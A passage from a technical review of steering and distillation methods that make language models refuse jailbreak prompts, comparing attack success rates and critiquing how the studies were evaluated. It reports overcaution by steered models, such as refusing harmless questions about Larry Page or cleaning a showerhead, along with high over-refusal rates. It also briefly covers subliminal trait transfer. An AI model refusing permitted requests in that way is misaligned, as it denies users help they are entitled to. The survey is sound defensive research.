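In the base run, the refusal token has a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹), or 27%, so the model would start to comply. After the correction, its probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99%. The gap between the two logits is −1 + 3α, so the refusal token scores higher once α exceeds one third. Because HCS always picks the highest-scoring token, a larger α would not change this choice. It matters only for tokens where the contrast between the runs is weaker or the base model's logits favor the competing token more strongly.

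The same formula looks simpler in terms of probabilities:

p_HCS ∝ p_base × (p_safety / p_cont)^α

A token's score rises if the token is more probable in the safety run than in the continuation run, and falls if it is less probable. If both kinds of amplification cause the same change, it cancels out. This is an advantage over amplifying safety heads in a single run, where side effects of the scaling directly affect the output.

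HCS also extrapolates beyond its setting of w = 3. If the logits changed in exact proportion to the scaling, HCS would have the same effect as one run with the safety heads scaled by 1 + α(w − 1) and the continuation heads by 1 − α(w − 1). With α = 3, those factors are 7 and −5. A real network's logits would not change proportionally over that range, and the effect of scaling one head had already levelled off above w = 4. HCS instead uses a moderate setting in each run and then extrapolates from the resulting logits.

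### What HCS achieved

Deng and colleagues tested four values of α on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Setting α to 0 gives the unmodified model, so the results show how the ASR changes as the correction gets stronger:

| α | LLaMA-2, JailbreakBench | LLaMA-2, MaliciousInstruct | Qwen2.5, JailbreakBench | Qwen2.5, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 26% | 58% | 36% | 68% |
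| 1 | 20% | 28% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 14% | 15% | 9% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 15% | 9% | 18% | 18% |

They chose α = 3 for LLaMA and α = 2 for Qwen. Their main results are therefore drops from 26% to 11% and from 58% to 10% in LLaMA, and from 36% to 9% and from 68% to 7% in Qwen.

As a control, they ran the same procedure with random heads instead of the selected ones. The ASRs were 24% and 53% for LLaMA and 30% and 67% for Qwen, close to those of the unmodified models. Most of the gain therefore depends on which heads the formula uses. As with the removal tests, a stricter control would use heads that influence the output about as much as the selected ones do.

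It is less clear how much the contrast adds to plain scaling. Amplifying three safety heads at w = 5 cut LLaMA's rate of harmful replies to 16% on both sets in a single run, compared with 11% and 10% for HCS. Across both sets, that is 32 harmful replies out of 200 versus 21, a difference that could partly be chance. Deng and colleagues do not state how many heads HCS amplifies, so the two settings may not match. It would be more informative to compare HCS with a single run that turns the safety heads up and the continuation heads down. If that worked as well as HCS, the other two runs would be unnecessary.

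Raising α can also increase harmful replies. Qwen's rose from 16 to 36 out of 200 between α = 2 and α = 4, a difference of about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. LLaMA's rose from 21 to 24 between α = 3 and α = 4, which could easily be chance.

One possible reason is that the formula corrects every token in the vocabulary, however improbable. Suppose the earlier example had a third token, with logits of −2 in the base run, 0 in the safety run and −2.5 in the continuation run. The base model would give it a probability of about 0.5%. Its combined score would be −2 + 2.5α, and the refusal token's is 2 + 1.5α, so HCS would pick this very unlikely token over the refusal once α exceeded 4. But an odd token explains broken text better than it explains a rising ASR, since the judge counts a useless reply as safe. It might steer the reply away from the model's usual refusal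 wording, after which the model goes on to comply. Deng and colleagues report only that the models differ in their sensitivity to α.

### Weaknesses in the test

Deng and colleagues chose α using the same two test sets on which they report the final scores, which tends to make a method look better than it is. In their published figures, choosing α on one set and scoring on the other gives 15% on JailbreakBench and 10% on MaliciousInstruct for LLaMA, and leaves Qwen's 9% and 7% unchanged. The selection of α may therefore have improved one result by about four points, but it did not create the effect, because even the worst of the four settings beat the unmodified model on both sets, in both models. The researchers also used these prompts to identify the safety heads, and the published figures cannot be used to correct for that.

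Each test set has only 100 prompts, so a result of 11 harmful replies has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19%. The 48- and 61-point improvements on MaliciousInstruct are far larger than this uncertainty. LLaMA's 15-point improvement on JailbreakBench is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The 32-token limit is a more serious problem, because a reply can begin with a refusal and become harmful later. Xu and colleagues found this in 31 of 250 replies with SafeDecoding, their earlier steering method. A test that stopped after the refusal would have counted all 31 as safe. HCS may be less prone to such reversals because it corrects every token, whereas SafeDecoding corrects only the first two, but checking this would require longer replies. Some of the unmodified models' replies may also have turned harmful only after the cutoff, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller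 than reported.

The results also don't separate refusals from collapsed output. The GPT-4 judge marks an attack as failed whenever the reply contains no meaningful harmful help, so nonsense also counts as a failed attack. The REINS experiment shows how much this can matter. HCS largely preserved the models' scores on general-ability tests in most cases, so widespread collapse seems unlikely, but those tests use harmless prompts. Counting coherent refusals on the harmful prompts would settle the question.

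Every ASR was measured on the same family of adversarial prompts that the researchers used to find the heads. The results therefore support the claim that amplifying these heads counters this attack, but they don't show whether it would counter others.

### Earlier methods based on contrast

HCS is a form of contrastive decoding, which compares two next-token distributions and shifts the model's output toward one and away from the other. Two safety methods from 2024 also used contrastive decoding, but they trained a second model to obtain the contrast.

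Xu and colleagues trained SafeDecoding's safer copy on the original model's own refusals of only 36 harmful queries. At the first two steps, the method limits the choice to at least five tokens that rank highly in both models, and raises the probability of those that are more likely under the safer copy. This restriction guards against the improbable tokens that HCS could select. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, SafeDecoding cut the ASR of six attacks from 40–100% to 0–9%. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a stock refusal phrase, so these percentages are not comparable with those for HCS.

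Banerjee, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, combined an internal intervention with a contrast and measured each separately. They averaged the outputs of influential attention heads over prompts containing examples of safe answers, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations. During decoding, they also steered the output away from that of a less safe copy of the model. These are the ASRs for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on two of their test sets:

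| Test set | Unmodified model | Vector only | Contrast only | Both (SafeInfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the contrast, and the vector alone did not help on TechHazardQA, a set of technology-related harmful requests. This is only weak evidence against amplifying safety heads, because Banerjee and colleagues chose heads that mattered across many ordinary tasks, not for their effect on refusal. HCS uses heads chosen for their effect on refusal and takes the contrast directly from them.

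*SafeInfer* also includes Self-CD in its comparison, a 2024 method that needs no second model. Self-CD contrasts the same model's output with and without a safety prompt, and it reached 3.3% on AdvBench. HCS is closest to Self-CD because both draw the contrast from a single set of weights. However, HCS requires someone to search each new model for the right heads, whereas Self-CD only requires a one-sentence safety prompt.

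Contrastive methods can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, Banerjee and colleagues report over-refusal rates of 17.8% for unmodified LLaMA-2, 20.1% with SafeInfer and 80.3% with SafeDecoding. Deng and colleagues did not run such a test on HCS or compare it with any of these methods, so there is no direct evidence that amplified heads provide a better contrast than a safety prompt or a second model.

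## Deciding when to intervene

Head Competition Steering corrects every token of every reply, even when the user's request is harmless. Adding a refusal direction has the same drawback, since it steers the model equally strongly whether a user asks how to wrap a present or how to build a weapon.

Steering every prompt toward refusal can make a model much less helpful. As a comparison for AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues added one refusal vector to every prompt in three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models resisted at least 99% of the attacks in the test, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 4.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 92.4%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of them, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 1%. The GSM8K score doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

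A gate is a test that decides whether, where or how strongly to steer. In the simplest case it adds one factor to the steering formula:

h′ = h + g · λr

The model runs unchanged when the gate value g is 0 and is steered at full strength when g is 1. Constant steering keeps g at 1. A gate can err by missing a harmful request, which the model then handles as it would have without steering, or by steering the model on a harmless one.

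### What a gate reads and how it responds

A gate can read the text of the prompt, the reply so far, or the model's activations. Reading text usually takes a second model. Most recent designs use activations because the model already computes them, and they often separate harmful from harmless requests even when the model goes on to answer the harmful ones.

A gate that checks only the prompt runs once, so it can't intervene if the reply turns harmful halfway through. A gate that checks every generated token can, but it runs hundreds of times per reply and could misfire each time.

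Gates also differ in how strongly they steer. Some are switches that set g to 0 or 1, so a false alarm affects a request as much as constant steering would. Others vary the strength and steer only slightly in doubtful cases. This reduces the effect of a single error, but it can also lead to slight steering on many requests that need none.

### A switch set by a condition vector

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built an early switch called CAST. It uses two vectors, a refusal vector r and a condition vector c that represents a type of prompt:

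h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · λr

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity. The function f returns 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Once the condition is met, CAST adds the refusal vector in all later forward passes.

In this basic form, the similarity equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. It measures how closely the activation lines up with c in either direction, and harmful prompts can have higher or lower values than harmless ones. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection. A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it, using a score that falls when the gate misses harmful prompts or fires on harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion weights, the search chose layer 7 and steering below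 a similarity of 0.048, so CAST treated a prompt as harmful when its activation was nearly perpendicular to c.

To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the main direction of variation between the two groups. They then tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions:

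| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the gate, the refusal vector raised refusals of both kinds of prompt.

An operator can also reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything except one type of request. This could produce an assistant that only discusses health, for example. The method worked better when the allowed topic was far in meaning from the others. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

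An important limit of these results is that the harmless prompts for fitting and testing both came from Alpaca. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on their three models, every model scored 0% on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. They think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. If so, it fired on practically all of them, perhaps because mathematics problems resemble one another and all fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Llama still answered 90.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, so a test of over-refusal alone would have missed the failure. Sheng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and a more careful threshold might have done better. But the result shows that a gate can fail badly on a kind of prompt absent from its fitting data.

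### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

An error rate of 2% on harmless prompts sounds small, but nearly all the requests a general assistant receives may be harmless. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a gate catches 95% of these and wrongly fires on 2% of the rest. These are assumed numbers, chosen to be fairly kind to the gate:

| | Requests | Gate fires | Gate doesn't fire |
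|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,930 | 979,070 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 interventions are warranted, or 4.5%. In general, if a share q of requests is harmful, the gate catches a share s of those and it fires on a share f of harmless requests, then the warranted share is

q·s / (q·s + (1 − q)·f)

The same gate would look excellent on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, because 98% of its interventions would be warranted. At the original rate of harmful requests, catching every one would raise the share of warranted interventions only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.7%. Half of the interventions would be warranted only if the gate fired on no more than about 0.1% of harmless requests.

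Test sets of the usual size are too small to establish a false-alarm rate that low. If a gate never fires on 500 harmless prompts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 6,000 false alarms in this example.

On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and 1.4 points on harmless ones. At the assumed mix of requests, it would refuse 640 more harmful requests and about 14,000 more harmless ones. The estimate for harmless requests is rough because it rests on seven extra refusals in 500 prompts. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 640 replies would have done and how much users lose from a false alarm. They lose the whole answer if the request is refused, but may lose nothing if a sentence is only slightly altered.

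### Fitting the push to the input

The cost of a false alarm is one reason to vary the strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, criticize CAST's all-or-nothing trigger and propose a continuous gate for each token and layer:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

T is any steering method, and g is a logistic classifier that estimates the probability that the activation h comes from unwanted text. For an ordinary refusal vector, T(h) = h + λr, and the formula reduces to h + g(h)·λr. A token with an estimated probability of 0.1 therefore gets a tenth of the full adjustment. The researchers report better results than CAST and AlphaSteer at reducing toxic language, which is a different task from refusing harmful requests. A classifier that can't tell the two kinds of text apart is a problem here too, because its estimates will stay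 around 0.5 and every token will get about half the adjustment unless the operator skips that layer.

AlphaSteer has no separate gate. It computes the steering vector from the activation itself, using a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues fit Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for malicious ones. They collect the last-token activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b, find the directions in which these activations have almost no component, and build a projection P that keeps only the part of an activation in those directions. They then set Δ = MP. Because P reduces the harmless activations to nearly zero, ΔH_b ≈ 0 whatever M is. They choose M by regularized least squares so that Δ maps the activations of malicious prompts close to r.

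Suppose activations had two coordinates, and all the sampled harmless prompts lay along the first axis, at points like (1, 0) and (5, 0). P would then erase the first coordinate and keep the second. If malicious prompts lay at (1, 2), the fitted map would add (y/2)·r to an activation (x, y), so they would get all of r. The harmless prompt at (5, 0) would get none. A harmless prompt unlike those sampled would get a fifth of r if it lay at (1, 0.4), and all of r if it lay at (1, 2).

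Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a large sample of harmless prompts will have at least a small component in almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest of these components, up to a percentage they choose, as zero. As a result, the push on harmless prompts is small but not exactly zero, even for prompts in the sample.

The results are the best of any method in their comparison. The attack success rates (ASRs) here are averages over seven kinds of adversarial prompt, and each arrow runs from the unsteered model to AlphaSteer:

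| Model | ASR | Harmless XSTest questions answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 8% | 92.4% → 91.2% | 45% → 46% | 81% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% → 3% | 97.2% → 95.6% | 67% → 65% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% → 2% | 82.0% → 79.2% | 44% → 43% | 79% → 79% |

The share of XSTest questions answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points in all three models, a small loss compared with the collapse under constant steering. Sheng and colleagues say it is unknown how well the method works on larger models and on reasoning models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add that Δ is a large matrix to fit. For a model with activations of length 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers per layer, so it may overfit when there are few examples.

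### Checking every token

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, test for harmful content at every step of the reply. They look for neurons in the MLP layers that are active on aggressive texts much more often than on harmless ones, and keep those that qualify in all seven languages they studied. The signal at each token is the average positive activation of this set S:

s = (1/|S|) · Σ max(a_u, 0)

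Here a_u is the activation of neuron u. The threshold θ is the 99th percentile of the signal on harmless validation texts. If s is at or below θ, the model continues untouched. If s is above θ, SEDATE dampens the neurons, pushes the residual stream toward harmless text, and recomputes the rest of the forward pass:

a_u ← (1 − γ) · a_u

h ← h + βv

The vector v points from the average activation on aggressive texts to the average on harmless ones. γ and β set the strength of the two changes. If the signal stays above θ for more than a set number of consecutive tokens, the program discards the reply and returns a fixed refusal.

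The benefit depends heavily on how much safety training a model already has. For English prompts, the share of replies that a safety classifier labelled unsafe fell by 50.7 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 1.1 points in its chat version. It fell by 40.1 points in Mistral's chat model and by 4.0 points in Qwen's. Annotators also compared 70 pairs of replies from the Llama base model, and in 34% of cases they judged the reply produced with SEDATE less coherent than the one produced with a safety prompt.

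Basu and colleagues say the threshold almost never fires on harmless input, but they calculate it from one signal value per validation text, while the running program tests every token. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 100-token reply would have a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real figure is probably lower because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, but it would still be above 1%.

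They also describe the fixed refusal as a guaranteed safety floor, but it works as one only if the signal stays high, because the count resets to zero whenever a single token falls to the threshold or below. A harmful reply that the neurons detect only now and then would never trigger the refusal.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use a learned boundary in place of a set of neurons. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains a small network b that should be positive for activations from safe replies and negative for activations from unsafe ones. The region where b(h) ≥ 0 counts as safe. When a new activation h falls outside it, the program looks at the step from the previous token's activation, h − h_prev, and replaces it with the nearest step u that satisfies

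∇b · u + α · b(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest, and α sets how quickly the activation has to return. The solution needs no search:

u = (h − h_prev) + k∇b, with k = −(∇b · (h − h_prev) + α · b(h)) / |∇b|²

The corrected activation is h_prev + u.

Suppose b was −0.3 at the previous token and is −0.5 now, and the gradient has length 1. The last step lowered b by about 0.2. With α = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, the new step has to raise b by at least 0.005, so k is 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.205. This brings b to about −0.295, which reverses the drift slightly but leaves the activation outside the safe region. With α = 1, the required rise would be 0.5, so k would be 0.7 and b would be about 0.2, inside the safe region.

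Tran and colleagues trained 14 boundaries, each on one category of harm, and merged them with a smooth version of the minimum. A single boundary cut Qwen2-1.5B's share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and the merged boundary cut it to 0.9%. Using the learned boundary only to decide when to apply older fixed-direction methods was much less effective, so most of the gain came from fitting the size and direction of each correction rather than from better detection.

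The main results, with over-refusal measured on XSTest and MMLU as a test of general knowledge, were:

| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
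| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The attack success rates are averages over nine kinds of attack. Tran and colleagues used the same nine kinds in training, but with different harmful requests. An attack left out of training still succeeded against Gemma 53% of the time.

Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that utility is preserved. The score was just as low (13.0%) at a tenth of the steering strength, and Qwen scored between 12.4% and 13.1% with three other steering methods. The cause is therefore probably something these methods share, perhaps the layer or the test set-up, rather than the size of the correction.

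### Filtering tokens instead of editing activations

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, leave the model's activations alone. Their method, on the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, estimates a value V for each possible next token, defined as the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the unmodified model continues from there. It then removes every token with a value below a threshold c:

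p_new(token) ∝ p(token) if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and values of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of c = 0.5, the first is excluded and the others rise to 75% and 25%. Their ratio stays at three to one, so the choice among the tokens that pass still follows the model's original probabilities. In practice, the program draws a batch of candidates from the model and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

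What sets this method apart is a limit on false alarms over the whole reply. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely. Among replies that would have been safe anyway, the share in which V ever falls below c is at most

c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

The proof uses the odds that a reply will turn out unsafe, (1 − V)/V, divided by the same odds at the start. For replies that end safely, this ratio starts at 1 and does not rise on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result, limits the probability that such a ratio ever reaches a level L to at most 1/L, however many tokens there are. If every prompt has p = 0.95, the limit is 5.3% at c = 0.5 and 21% at c = 0.8. For prompts with p = 0.5, the limit is already 100% at c = 0.5, so it rules nothing out.

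The limit assumes that V is exact, but in practice a small network estimates V from the activations. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set c using held-out safe replies, so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. In their tests, the actual share closely followed the chosen one.

The safety gains came with settings that tolerated frequent unnecessary intervention. In one set of experiments, the share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. The tolerated rates of unnecessary intervention were 45%, 85% and 65% respectively. An intervention may change only a word, so these rates are much less serious than refusing half of all harmless requests. But these runs did not demonstrate a large safety gain together with a low rate of unnecessary intervention. The same language model also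 labelled the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with that model.

### Is harmless behavior preserved by construction?

SEDATE leaves the model unchanged at any token where the signal is at or below the threshold. Basu and colleagues write that it does nothing on harmless content, so that quality is "preserved by construction", but the design doesn't guarantee that harmless content will always keep the signal from exceeding the threshold.

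In tests by Basu and colleagues, scores on GSM8K and two other English benchmarks stayed within 0.23 points of the unmodified models'. But when the models summarized news articles, the overlap with reference summaries fell from 29.8 to 24.6 in one chat model and from 24.7 to 20.3 in another, a loss of about 18% in each. They explain that articles about violence or crime can activate the aggression neurons even though summarizing them is harmless. The gate responds to the subject of a text, and journalists, nurses and content moderators may work with such subjects all day.

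BarrierSteer gives indirect evidence of the same problem. Raising its strength setting, α, increases the correction only for activations that the boundary classifies as unsafe, so it would not affect harmless prompts if the boundary never misjudged them. In Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 increased over-refusal on XSTest from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%. The boundary must therefore have misclassified many harmless prompts even at α = 0.01, where the correction was too weak for the errors to show. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned boundary capturing what is actually unsafe, and that it covers activations and not the generated text.

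For AlphaSteer, the corresponding condition is whether a prompt resembles the sample of harmless prompts. The method barely steers a prompt whose activation lies in the directions that the sample covers, but the projection does not guarantee this for a harmless prompt whose activation lies outside them. Adding more kinds of harmless prompt to the sample protects more harmless prompts from steering, but leaves fewer directions in which the method can steer malicious ones.

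The calibration in value-filtered decoding explicitly assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the held-out prompts. An operator who calibrated the filter on everyday chat and then offered the model to a newsroom would have no guarantee for the newsroom's requests until someone recalibrated the filter on them.

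## Training a student model to reproduce the steered behaviour

A gate limits how often steering happens, but the operator still has to run the intervention whenever the model writes a reply. Distillation moves the effect of steering into the weights. Developers use the steered model as a teacher and train a second model, the student, to give similar next-token probabilities. The student then runs without any added vectors or scaled heads, but the operator can no longer change the strength of the steering from one reply to the next.

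### Three meanings of "small"

A "small" student may have few trained parameters, be a smaller network than its teacher, or need fewer forward passes for each token. The student that Deng and colleagues trained to imitate Head Competition Steering (HCS) has few trained parameters and needs fewer passes, but it isn't a smaller network. It is the same 7-billion-weight model that they steered, with a small addition trained by LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

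W′ = W + (s/r) · BA

Here r is the rank and s is a scaling factor. Deng and colleagues used r = 8 and s = 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The whole model still runs for every token, but once instead of the three times HCS requires.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also trained students the same size as their teachers. This report calls the method SafeSteer-D, with D for distillation, because an unrelated steering method from 2025 has the same name. The SafeSteer-D teacher adds one vector in a single forward pass, so distillation saves very little computation at inference. The student is useful because it can be more selective than the teacher, which refuses almost everything.

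### How weights can absorb a steering vector

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that training can reproduce the effect of steering, although steering changes activations and training changes weights. They added a vector to a model's activations, had the model generate text, and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on that text. The training shifted the student's activations in a direction aligned with the added vector, even when that vector was random.

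In related experiments, a system prompt gave the teacher a preference, such as loving cats, and the teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on 10,000 of these samples picked up many of the preferences. Adding the student's learned direction to an untrained model largely reproduced the preference. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the related behavior. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the researchers trained all the weights than when they used LoRA.

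*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes tens of thousands of examples as typical for demonstrations of subliminal learning, where the training text does not express the trait being learned. A refusal displays the behaviour openly, which probably helps explain why Deng and colleagues could use only a few hundred prompts. HCS combines three sets of logits, which is more complicated than adding a vector. Deng and colleagues didn't examine whether the student's own safety heads became stronger.

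### Distilling Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues first ran HCS on the 520 AdvBench prompts and saved the replies. They then trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position in those replies:

L = (1/|M|) · Σ KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher), summed over the positions t in M

M is the set of reply positions, so the loss ignores prompt tokens. In the earlier invented two-token example, the base model gave the refusal token a probability of 27%, and HCS raised it to 99%. A student that starts with the base model's probabilities has a loss of about 3.1 at that position. If training raises its refusal probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.18.

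The order of the teacher and student distributions in the KL divergence affects what the student learns easily. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) show in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), produces small gradients for tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the refusal token has a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and 0.001 under the student. The gradient on its logit has a size of 0.90 with forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), but only 0.009 with reverse KL. This matters less for chat models, which can already refuse, than it would for a student with no safety training.

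Training ran for five passes over the data. With replies limited to 32 tokens, the data contained at most 16,640 reply tokens. The resulting attack success rates (ASRs) under adversarial prompting were:

| Model | LLaMA-2, JailbreakBench | LLaMA-2, MaliciousInstruct | Qwen2.5, JailbreakBench | Qwen2.5, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 26% | 58% | 36% | 68% |
| HCS teacher | 11% | 10% | 9% | 7% |
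| Distilled student | 9% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, same LoRA settings | 8% | 10% | 18% | 11% |

The students kept practically all of the reduction achieved by HCS, and Deng and colleagues say that the student often matches or slightly surpasses its teacher. The differences in ASR are too small to need an explanation. With 100 prompts per test set, a 95% confidence interval for the LLaMA student's 9% runs from about 5% to 16%, which includes its teacher's 11%. Deng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that steering during generation can cause instabilities which training smooths out.

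Across both sets, the LLaMA student and its teacher each gave 21 harmful replies out of 200, while the Qwen student gave 13 and its teacher 16. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, since they answered the same prompts. But even if the two Qwen models differed on only three prompts and the student was safer on all three, which is the case most favorable to the student, chance would produce a result this one-sided, in either direction, a quarter of the time. The student's better scores on general ability are stronger evidence that training reduces side effects.

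The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning better shows whether HCS was worth the effort. In LLaMA, ordinary fine-tuning reduced harmful replies as much as distillation did. In Qwen, the fine-tuned model gave 29 harmful replies out of 200 and the distilled student gave 13, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Distillation from HCS is therefore probably safer than ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen, and it preserved general ability better in both models.

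The student learned only from text that its teacher had written, but Strauss and colleagues point out that a deployed student has to continue its own text. Most of the HCS replies were presumably refusals, so the training hardly covered cases where the student has already begun to help with a harmful request. The training also left out the later parts of replies because of the 32-token limit.

Deng and colleagues don't say whether the training prompts had the same adversarial form as the test prompts. If they did, the student was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on, and it might do worse against others.

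### SafeSteer-D and its fifty safety tokens

Li and colleagues instead train the student on its own replies, a method Strauss and colleagues call on-policy distillation. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would have given at each point.

The teacher is a copy of the chat model with a refusal direction added at every token position in one layer. Li and colleagues extracted the direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The steered model gave harmful help on at most 0.07% of requests, averaged over seven test sets. But it also refused to explain who Larry Page is or recommend an easy way to clean a showerhead.

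Imitating such a model in every respect would be a poor goal. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the training to 50 safety tokens, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000. They select these tokens in four steps:

1. The steered teacher writes eight replies to each of the 160 harmless instructions. Since it refuses nearly everything, these are mostly refusals.
2. At each of the first few positions, the program computes log(p_teacher / p_base) for every token in the vocabulary.
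3. The 200 tokens with the highest values at that position each get one vote.
4. The 50 tokens with the most votes overall become the safety tokens.

Li and colleagues used the first seven positions for Qwen models and the first five for Llama models. A token could receive up to 160 × 8 × 7 = 8,960 votes in Qwen. Counting votes instead of adding values keeps a token with one extreme value from dominating the list.

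The list for Qwen2.5-7B consisted of openings such as "I" and "Sorry" when it covered only the first position. Extending it to seven positions added words like "illegal" and "harmful", which help explain a refusal. Safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply, and training on these later words could help with that problem.

For the training itself, the student writes eight replies to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position, the loss is a reverse KL restricted to the set S of safety tokens:

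L = Σ p_student(v) · log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)), summed over the tokens v in S

The program averages this over all positions and replies. It goes through the prompts once, four at a time, which makes 25 batches.

As printed, this loss is lowest when the student gives a safety token about 37% of the teacher's probability, not when the two match. For one safety token with teacher probability q and student probability p, the loss is p · ln(p/q), which is zero when p = q but falls to −q/e when p = q/e. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss pulls the student toward 0.33. An ordinary KL divergence avoids this because it also counts the tokens outside S. If the training code follows the formula, the student is learning a weaker version of the teacher's refusals, although 25 batches may not bring it close to the minimum.

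### What SafeSteer-D achieved

Li and colleagues tested four chat models on seven sets of harmful requests and five tests of general ability. These are the averages when the program always picks the most probable token:

| Model | ASR | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.68 → 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.90 → 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.61 → 62.86 |
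| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.64 → 63.18 |

The starting ASRs are far lower than in the HCS tests, which used adversarial prompting, so we can't use these results to rank the two methods. For Qwen2.5-7B, the seven separate results average 1.60%, not the published 1.48%, but this difference barely affects the findings.

The Qwen models became clearly safer. Much of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from SORRY-Bench, where the rate of harmful replies fell from 19.3% to 7.3%. Llama-3-8B improved only slightly, and another method, BFPO, reached a harmful-reply rate of 2.49% on the same model with almost the same general ability score (63.02). BFPO trains on preferences between replies and used the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, whereas SafeSteer-D used 100 prompts from it. Li and colleagues set the learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models than for Qwen, which may partly explain why the Llama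 models changed so little.

The average general ability score fell by less than one point in three models and rose slightly in the fourth. However, the win rate fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points in all four models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark included in that average that compares answers to everyday instructions with those of an older model.

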